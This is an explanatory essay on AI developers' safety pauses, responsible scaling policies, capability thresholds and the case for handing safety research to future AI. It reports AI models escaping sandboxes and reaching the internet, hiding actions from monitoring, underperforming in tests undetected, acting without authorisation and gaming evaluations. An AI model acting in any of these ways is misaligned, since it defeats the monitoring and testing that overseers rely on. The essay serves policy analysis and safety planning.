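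OpenAI soon had to stop again, suspending training of its most capable models for 11 days after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found before restarting on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes. By late October, OpenAI had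 also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

These pauses came quickly and produced real repairs, but they were short. No incident prompted the longest one. On 30 November, in a second essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed *pre-training* its next flagship model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and is moving more than 100 other employees. This is a large number of people compared with the existing safety field, though not all of their new work is safety research. Delaying advanced AI by a full six weeks would give the field about 127 more researcher-years, but the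 real gain is smaller because competitors can keep training and Anthropic's smaller experiments continue.

Amodei now wants Congress to make slowing down compulsory. The Chinese edition of the same article, UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, gives more of his proposals. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, which would close the gap in the White House's August plan. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help develop the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and said the limit could rise as safeguards improve. They didn't explain what role the government should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

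David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan *regulatory capture*, meaning rules that suit established companies because smaller ones can't afford to follow them. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the public is watching this debate and is wary of the industry. Both sides have money at stake. Each new model costs much more than the last, so a slower race could help Anthropic and OpenAI make a profit. Jensen Huang, who rejects the call to slow down, runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. The companies' motives give politicians a reason to discount the warning, whether or not the danger is real.

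The US government has so far preferred voluntary measures. President Trump was sceptical of calls to slow down, and on 29 September the leading companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. Ya Libnan reports that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, there were no new laws and no real enforcement. Biologists managed a voluntary pause in 1974, but they weren't competing for customers. AI companies that agree to slow down together may also be breaking competition law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A foundation waiting for a warning can therefore expect companies to respond by moving staff and stopping training for a few weeks, but it shouldn't count on a law within months.

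## Tying safeguards to capability thresholds

AI companies can decide how to respond to a warning before it comes, without waiting for a law. Several have published policies that follow the milestone-triggered schedule. In them, the companies name a dangerous capability, promise to test new models for it, leave a safety margin, and say which safeguards will apply once a model has it.

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the original idea that a developer should state what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI.

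### If-then commitments

In an *if-then commitment*, a developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying the model if the safeguards aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea, explained it for newcomers in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

In his main example, the *tripwire* is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say over 10%, of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The person might have a college education, $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A company whose model can do this may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from getting the advice. It must also store the model's *weights* (the numbers the network learned in training) where terrorists are highly unlikely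 to obtain them. If it can't do both, it shouldn't deploy or even keep the model.

If-then commitments appeal because people can agree on what to do if a model reaches a tripwire even when they disagree about when that will happen. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million. One executive thinks there is a 90% chance that the company's models will reach the tripwire within three years, and another thinks the chance is 5%. They probably won't agree to buy the safeguards today. Under an if-then commitment, the worried executive expects to spend $90 million on protection she considers necessary, while the sceptic expects to spend $5 million plus the cost of testing.

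It is hard to test whether a model has reached a tripwire, because the ideal experiment would ask novices to make a real weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and nobody can run that experiment. Researchers can instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless microbe, or have a human expert play the part of the AI to find out where advice helps most. Most tests are much simpler, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on these probably lacks the dangerous ability, but one that does well may still lack it. Developers can therefore leave a buffer by applying the safeguards when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire.

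### Three companies' frameworks

The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which Karnofsky describes.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers with thresholds | Known and new chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Severe risks, including one similar to Karnofsky's example |
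| Response at a threshold | Follows its own plans, and recommends stronger measures for the whole industry | *High*: safeguards before release. *Critical*: safeguards during development too | Chooses security and deployment measures case by case |
| If safeguards aren't ready | Promises to delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors | Doesn't release a High model, and halts development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | Puts work on hold or adds further precautions |

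Anthropic and OpenAI both worry about automated research, but their thresholds for it differ. Anthropic's is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, AI is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend points to further acceleration. OpenAI's equivalent, its Critical level, is met by a superhuman research agent, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

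METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, is almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold. Its plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times includes values above and below that threshold, but is entirely below OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up.

Anthropic has found this threshold hard to define. In July 2026 it added that steady progress wouldn't meet it, even if progress would have slowed dramatically without AI's help. Anthropic also has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI doesn't track manipulation under its *Preparedness Framework*, but its separate *Frontier Governance Framework* includes risk tiers for manipulation and loss of control.

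### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped that commitment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives several reasons. Test results had often been too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so they could not persuade anyone outside the company. Governments had acted slowly. A single company might also be unable to provide the strictest safeguards. The research organisation RAND considers its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible", and thinks reaching it will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic also argues that if it paused while others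 continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them.

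Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation the rewrite was meant to address. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, and its postponement of pre-training in November suggests it meant this. But it hasn't promised to pause in those cases, so outsiders can't hold it to doing so.

Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company could always revise the policy, and that it had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. A critic commented on the LessWrong copy that Anthropic employees had said "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy did bind the company. Mowshowitz treats the change as a matter of trust. GovAI thinks that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better than a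 commitment the company won't follow.

Karnofsky is right about what the text says, but the critic is complaining about what people reasonably believed. Someone who supported Anthropic in 2024 because they believed it would stop if necessary was relying on a promise the company could back out of. They now have good reason to give less weight to similar promises from any company.

### How early the work has to start

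The old pledge also dealt with lead time. If a company will delay a model until its safeguards are ready, late safeguards don't put anyone at risk. If it won't, the safeguards have to be ready when the capability arrives.

Suppose capability doubles every *D* months, and testing and building the safeguards takes *L* months. Work then has to start when capability reaches this fraction of the threshold:

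$$f=2^{-L/D}$$

The table gives the fraction for three doubling times, which roughly span the readings of METR's time-horizon trend.

| Time needed (*L*) | Doubling in 7 months | Doubling in 4 months | Doubling in 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 50% | 30% | 19% |
| 12 months | 30% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 20 months | 14% | 3% | 0.9% |
| 60 months | 0.3% | 0.003% | under 0.0001% |

If the danger begins when a model can complete 40-hour tasks, a company that needs 12 months to prepare safeguards has to start well before then. It has to start when models can complete tasks of about 12 hours if that length doubles every 7 months, 5 hours if it doubles every 4 months, or 2.3 hours if it doubles every 2.9 months.

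These figures are only an illustration. They assume that growth is steady, tests measure capability correctly, people know where the danger begins, and extra staff can't shorten the work. If the danger begins at half the capability level the company expected, the company loses one doubling time, which is four of its 12 months in the middle column.

Anthropic's safeguards suggest what *L* might be. According to its log of policy updates (2026), Anthropic was already building protections to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons in October 2024. It activated them in May 2025, so the work took at least seven months, or 20 months if we count from its first policy, which already called for them.

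A buffer also gives less time when progress speeds up. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold gap in *effective compute* (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) between the models it had tested and the dangerous level. Anthropic now illustrates a doubling in the pace of progress with effective compute that grows ninefold a year and then 81-fold. A sixfold gap lasts about ten months at the slower rate and five at the faster one. The policy then required tests every three months, so a model could be in the buffer for three of those months before anyone noticed.

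Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024. It said the science of testing wasn't mature enough to show how large the buffer should be, and admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish a buffer.

Lead time also weakens the bargain between the two executives. If the safeguards take a year to build, the sceptic has to pay for them while the model is still well short of the tripwire, which is what he wanted to avoid. Our foundation's doctoral programme takes five years. If capability doubles every four months, the programme would have to start when models are at 0.003% of the threshold, and nobody could use a milestone that early. The foundation can use milestones to decide when to build a new test, but it has to start the doctoral programme based on a forecast or not at all.

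### OpenAI's cyber levels

In February 2026, OpenAI released its first model treated as High in cybersecurity. A model at that level can remove bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish when given only a goal.

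On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after tests over the previous few days, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that it had. In tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and broken out of its protected environment to run commands on the computer. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

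The first High model came only about six months before a possible Critical one. A company that had used High as the signal to start a 12-month safety programme would have been about halfway through it when the possible Critical model arrived.

Some protections were ready. Since February, OpenAI had been strengthening its models' refusals, its filters for dangerous requests and its detection of misuse. Astra refused 91.5% of the harmful requests in a set of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. But attackers can try more than once, so the filters and misuse detection still matter. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

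The safeguards for *developing* such a model were less advanced. In April 2025 OpenAI had said it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Sixteen months later, it announced new security controls and, the same day, paused only the Astra work that didn't meet them. If those controls count as the safeguards it had to specify, OpenAI followed its rule, but it didn't describe them that way in the announcement.

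OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the work that remained on 18 August. Monitoring had previously covered coding agents and the most advanced training runs, but not all work in which models used tools. Extending it used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. A significant number of Astra projects had not yet moved to more secure systems, and some smaller experimental training runs were still on hold when OpenAI confirmed the Critical level.

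At release, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also stop other customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

The framework made a difference, because OpenAI restricted work on Astra within a day of concluding that it might be Critical. It is less clear how much of the slowdown was due to the threshold. The two-week training pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, which did not involve Astra, and OpenAI was already tightening security because of that attack. The threshold also gave no advance warning. Employees were already working with Astra when the tests flagged it, although models at the Critical level should have safeguards in place during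 development.

Much of the work on the Critical safeguards had begun before August, and a research model still got onto the internet later in September. The 27 days between the announcement and the release are therefore a poor measure of how long such safeguards take to build.

### Tests that miss and thresholds that move

Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

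Anthropic has applied safeguards when it is unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. This works well for protections that one company can manage on its own. It works less well for a joint pause, because a rival or a government can reasonably ask for better evidence before giving up so much.

Tests can also make a model look weaker than it is. Anthropic found that some of its early tests had left out basic ways of getting better answers, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. More worryingly, a model might do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests without being detected. Astra was following instructions, so the result doesn't show that it hides its abilities by choice, but it does make a low score weaker evidence of safety than it was for earlier models.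 OpenAI's framework allows for this by assuming a cautious upper limit on what the model can do, which relies on judgement instead of the score.

Companies also change the thresholds themselves. Anthropic originally planned to require stronger safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own. In October 2024 it removed this automatic requirement and decided that such models would instead lead to more testing and faster preparation of the safeguards. In May 2025, the month it activated its stronger protections, it dropped the requirement that they stop sophisticated insiders. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting its own framework.

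*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes testing for this kind of drift by considering what people would have written in 2020. It suggests that they would have called for a pause if AI appeared to deceive its developers or pretended to share their aims. Models have since done these things, or nearly done them, so the post concludes that companies should pause now.

Karnofsky expected early commitments to need changing. He wrote that many of the tests and safeguards people were then working on could look ill-conceived after another year or two. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he argued for releasing imperfect policies early and improving them. This is a fair reply to the 2020 test, since people then knew little about which behaviour would be dangerous. But the same argument could be used to excuse almost any revision, so the reason for each change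 matters.

Anthropic has a useful rule that it should avoid weakening its safety goals simply because it can't meet them. Its change to the self-copying threshold follows this rule, because the company had concluded that the ability was less dangerous than it first thought. The insider exclusion arguably does too. Anthropic explained that the main danger from weapons advice comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one. Dropping the pledge to pause is harder to defend under this rule, because Anthropic had not found that the danger was smaller. Its reasons were mostly about what it could achieve alone.

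### Rivals who don't wait

Both METR and Karnofsky said from the start that voluntary commitments wouldn't be enough. Karnofsky suggested an *escape clause*, which would let a company stop following its commitments if a developer without such commitments is close to building a stronger model. Similarly, OpenAI may change its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

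Without an escape clause, a careful company could fall behind and lose its influence, but an escape clause lets a single careless company release all the others from their promises. Karnofsky's solution is regulation, probably with international coordination. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, but these requirements fall far short of making every developer stop at the same threshold.

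Until such rules exist, a company can wait only as long as its lead lasts. If safeguards take 12 months and the company is three months ahead and willing to use all of that lead, it needs to start nine months before it reaches the threshold. At a four-month doubling time, it would start when capabilities are at 21% of the threshold instead of 12.5%. Only the leading company can use this extra time, and it has to know how far ahead it is.

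The other way to start later is to do the work faster. OpenAI expects that AI models will soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models. If OpenAI is right, *L* will shrink as capability grows, and the fractions in the table will be too low.

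## Leaving safety work to future AI systems

If AI models can take over most of a company's security work, they may also be able to do much of the work in safety research. This is another reason to hesitate before front-loading safety work, because a foundation's researchers could spend years on a problem that AI systems will later solve in days.

In *Which questions can't we punt?* (February 2026), Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob apply this reasoning to AI strategy research, which studies what people should do about advanced AI. They argue that researchers should *punt*, or put off, any question that can wait until AI can help answer it, even if it matters more than the questions that can't wait. In their view, human researchers are responsible for the period until a month or two after the world's capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's level. They guess that this will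 take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15.

If the capacity of the whole safety field also grew a hundredfold, its 1,100 people could do our foundation's 100 researcher-years of work in about eight hours. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate that if current trends continue until AI contributes as much research effort as people do, AI's contribution will then grow at least 25-fold each year. At that rate, total research effort would pass 100 times the human level about 17 months after AI matched people. However, this estimate covers only cognitive effort, and results would come more slowly in research that depends on slow experiments.

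Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors would postpone any question about a late stage of AI development unless there is a particular reason to answer it now. They would postpone most work on governing superintelligence, dividing up distant galaxies and designing deals with misaligned AI. They want more work on how AI will soon affect institutions, whether systems short of superintelligence could seize power, and which uses of AI people should develop first. They would also work on basic concepts now, because AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can invent better ones. They recommend a quick first answer to many of the postponed questions, in case they are wrong about what can wait.

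This argument is about which topics to work on, and it doesn't favour saving researcher-years. If human labour will soon be a tiny share of all safety labour, the foundation should use its hundred researcher-years before then, on problems that come up early. A donor who accepts the argument might still save money, partly because it can buy AI labour later.

### Adding or multiplying

The value of today's research also depends on how human and AI work combine. A 2025 forum post, *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, describes two simple models. In the additive model, making AI safe takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether people or AI systems do it. In the multiplicative model, people direct the AI systems' research and judge the results, so the more people understand, the more useful research they get from the AI.

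Suppose people have done 100 units of research by the time AI help arrives, and could have done 110 if they had started earlier.

| Model | Total with 100 human units | Total with 110 human units | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive: AI adds 900 units | 1,000 | 1,010 | 1% |
| Multiplicative: AI multiplies human work by 10 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 10% |

If AI becomes ten times as powerful, the gain from the extra human work falls to about 0.1% in the additive model but stays at 10% in the multiplicative one. Even someone who gives the multiplicative model a 20% chance should expect the ten extra units to add 28 units to the total in the table (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 10).

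One reader doubted that a shortage of expert supervisors would hold back research for long. The reader expected people's inability to safely use the most powerful systems to be a bigger obstacle, and therefore recommended work on overseeing AI, which would also help with every other problem. The post's author replied that nobody can yet measure the chance of a catastrophe well enough to say when oversight is adequate, and that learning to do so takes fundamental research. On either view, some of today's work is worth more than the additive model implies, but which researchers to fund depends on which view is right.

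Another reader found language models useful only on subjects they already almost understood, because otherwise they couldn't tell a good answer from a convincing wrong one. This supports the multiplicative model. It also points to a danger, since a supervisor who misunderstands the problem could use AI to do ten times as much work in the wrong direction.

### Decisions that come before the help

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to a stronger version of the case for waiting, which says that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for, because a misaligned superintelligence would make all the others irrelevant and an aligned one could solve them. They agree that some work can wait. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, for example, there is little point in paying people to search for more drug candidates by hand. But they give several reasons why other work can't wait.

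Some dangers may arrive before AI can help with them. A small group could use moderately advanced AI to take control of a country or an AI company. The group would then control any superintelligence developed later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

Some opportunities also close long before the danger arrives. Countries are already setting precedents for autonomous weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027, and the last significant international agreement has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Cotton-Barratt et al. list space governance among the subjects to postpone, but under their own rule, work on an agreement expected around 2027 would be an exception, while work on dividing distant galaxies could still wait.

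Time lags are another reason not to leave all safety work to future AI systems. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and politicians usually serve for years, so an election held before an intelligence explosion may decide who is in charge during it. People also need time to learn about the issues they will have to decide. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

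Countries may also agree to share power more easily while nobody knows who will win. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of controlling everything after superintelligence arrives, and a rival offers it a guaranteed 20% share. If the country values power at the square root of its share, the guarantee is worth 0.45 and the gamble only 0.20. A country that has already won has no such reason to share. But a deal made beforehand works only if something forces the winner to keep it, so before the race ends, researchers would also have to find a way to enforce it.

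Finally, early work can make AI help arrive sooner or be more useful. People can collect the data that AI will need for a particular problem, or remove the procurement rules that stop officials from using it. They can also influence whether AI advisers challenge politicians or flatter them, and whether only a few people have access to the best advice. If AI research effort grows 25-fold a year, bringing it forward by three months gives 2.2 times as much effort on any given date.

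These reasons are broad enough to justify many projects, since almost any institution takes time to build. A funder relying on them should ask which decision a project will affect, when people will make that decision, and whether the project can finish by then.

### What extra labour can't speed up

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had already criticised plans to leave most of the work until late. *“Endgame safety” for AGI* defines *endgame safety* as work that people do only when they are about to run, or are already running, AI that could escape their control. Some of this work is unavoidable, because nobody can check AGI's code for bugs before the code exists. But Byrnes rejects the argument that resources should move from present research to the endgame because researchers will know more by then.

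Byrnes points out that future researchers will be short of time, because a less careful developer may go ahead if they wait. Hiring more people won't make up the lost years for work that has to be done in sequence, such as developing new concepts. Researchers may also discover that the whole approach to building AI was wrong when it is too late to start again.

Byrnes was writing about human researchers. AI systems could think faster as well as work in greater numbers, so they might shorten stages of research that adding people can't. If an AI system did a two-year stage of theoretical work ten times as fast, the stage would take about ten weeks. Byrnes's point about persuasion is harder to answer. He thinks some scientific ideas, such as plate tectonics, won general acceptance only after stubborn opponents had died. Even if research speeds up, a company's executives or a parliament won't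 change their minds correspondingly faster, so work that depends on their agreement has to start earlier.

He also criticises people who want AGI sooner so that endgame safety can begin. He compares this to putting every safety researcher into hibernation for some years, then waking them to carry on. One reader doubted that many people seriously held this view, and another gave a more considered reason for hurrying. If three companies have the best models and one of them cares mostly about safety, perhaps a third of automated research will go to safety. If five less careful companies catch up in the next two years, the share may fall to an eighth. The second reader admitted that this rests on many assumptions, including that early systems can do useful safety research at all. Still, a large supply of AI labour doesn't guarantee much safety work, because the owners of the AI decide what it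 does.

### Preparing to hand the work over

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, thinks people should already be using AI for safety work. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, he also argues against building AGI and then asking it to "solve alignment". He says the instruction is too vague, people wouldn't know whether they could trust the system, and they might not be able to tell a good solution from a bad one.

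Hobbhahn distinguished automating a *pipeline* (a procedure that people have already designed) from automating the research that produces new ideas. He thought AI could already help with many pipelines but was much more sceptical about automating research.

One of his examples is a pipeline for *trusted monitoring*, in which a model that people have reason to trust watches another's actions. Before a new model is ready, researchers prepare tests of whether it colludes with other models or deliberately underperforms. If the model passes these tests when it arrives, they can use it straight away as a monitor or to build better safety tests. The aim is for each generation of AI to make the next one safer as soon as possible.

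To prepare for automated research, Hobbhahn suggests that some researchers spend much of their time writing detailed proposals for AI systems to carry out later, and developing measures of success that are hard to cheat. He also wants safety methods that reliably improve with more computing power, so that a company could spend $1 billion on safety and know roughly what it would gain. As a trial, a funder could give a new organisation $2.5 million, with $400,000 reserved for a series of runs, each costing about twice as much as the last. If the results improved predictably, the funder would pay for larger runs; otherwise it would close the project or try something else.

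Hobbhahn expects almost all of this preparation to become obsolete once AI systems match top human researchers, but he still considers it worthwhile because a head start of months could matter when AI is advancing quickly. One person working on a similar project replied that setting up the necessary infrastructure could take over two years. Another commenter warned that automating experiments without the underlying theory could set off rapid self-improvement before anyone knew how to keep a superintelligence safe.

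### How much work to leave for later

Since nobody knows whether AI help will arrive in time, Ord responded to Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors by working out how much to do now on a question that AI may later answer. He assumed logarithmic returns, as Cotton-Barratt had in 2015. Let *w* be a question's importance, *q* the chance that later AI work does *not* make today's work on it redundant, and *x* the work people do on it now. If all the questions have to share a total of *X* researcher-years, the best plan maximises the sum of *wq* ln *x*, which gives each question

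$$x_i=X\,\frac{w_iq_i}{\sum_j w_jq_j}$$

The effort on each question is therefore proportional to the question's importance multiplied by the chance that the work will still be needed. Suppose our foundation must divide its 100 researcher-years between an urgent question that AI can't help with in time and a later question that is five times as important.

| Chance that AI makes work on the later question redundant | Later question | Urgent question |
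|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83 | 17 |
| 50% | 71 | 29 |
| 90% | 33 | 67 |
| 99% | 5 | 95 |

At 90%, the later question has a weight of 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 against 1 for the urgent question, so it still gets a third of the effort. Ord concluded that the expected arrival of AI help should affect what people work on but not rule out any topic. He treated AI help as either overwhelming or absent, and wasn't sure how to allow for anything in between.

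Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that AI will do a very large amount of work on a question before people need the answer. Outsiders may not have access to the best systems, AI may improve faster at engineering than at philosophy, and people may need the answer early to leave time to convince others.

Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics but thought that confidence above 90% was often reasonable. He gave the analogy of someone before the industrial revolution predicting that people would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the Moon. If he is right and the chance is 99%, the foundation would give the later question only 5 researcher-years instead of 33.

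He also pointed out that today's work on the later question matters mainly if AI help fails to arrive, so people should ask how much they could achieve in that case. He wasn't sure whether their influence would be greater or smaller then. If each researcher-year did twice as much good in that case, the later question's weight at 90% would double to 1 and it would get half the effort. Another option he raised is making AI help more likely to arrive in time. This lowers *q* in the formula and so reduces the need for other early work.

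### What automated researchers have done

The best evidence that AI can already do safety research comes from problems with clear tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI systems to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The systems proposed training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general abilities.

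The AI systems' best methods significantly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the researchers had held back, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting the AI systems with ideas from experienced researchers didn't improve the results, which is good evidence for leaving some work to AI. But the AI systems still needed people to name the failures and build the benchmarks first.

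*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) studied what happens when there is no such target. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. The papers' authors graded the results and rejected both attempts. The agents had done all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

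Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. The main runs also used Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models now outperform. Still, the two studies together fit Hobbhahn's expectation that AI would be useful for well-defined procedures before it could be trusted to find new directions.

AI companies report faster progress inside their own laboratories. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company had reported that Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May.

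OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) adds that people had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

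None of these figures measures how much faster research becomes. If AI takes over a fraction *a* of the work and people still have to do the rest at their usual speed, the same staff can do at most

$$S=\frac{1}{1-a}$$

times as much. If *a* is 26%, *S* is only 1.35, and a hundredfold increase requires AI to take over 99% of the work. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled suggests that AI also helps with work it doesn't lead. But if people need a tenth of their present working time to choose problems and check results, output can't rise more than tenfold, however many AI researchers a company runs.

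The company figures also cover AI research in general, most of which makes models more capable. A developer can see whether a new training method is faster or scores higher, but it is much harder to tell whether the method has made a model honest or only taught it to behave well in tests. Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by using a held-out benchmark and separate audits, but those also depend on observable behaviour. Their results also don't show that AI systems could find a kind of failure that nobody has described yet.

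Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 proposals for making a model safe, and ten of them would work. A test that passes 95% of the good proposals and 5% of the bad ones will pass about 59, of which 16% work. Producing ten times as many proposals of the same quality doesn't change that percentage. Cutting the share of bad proposals that pass to 0.5% raises the percentage that work to 66%. But the AI systems might write proposals to pass the test, either because people rewarded them for passing or because they are trying to mislead people. If 20% of the bad proposals get through as a result, fewer than 5% of those that pass will work.

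For this reason, Hobbhahn wants people to prepare measures that are hard to cheat, and to study how a model might try to cheat them, before they have thousands of proposals to judge. To measure deception in today's models, they can at least start from existing benchmarks. Nobody has an equivalent test for the 15-year theory of safe goals that the foundation considered funding, so even if an AI system produced a complete theory next year, people might need years to decide whether to rely on it.
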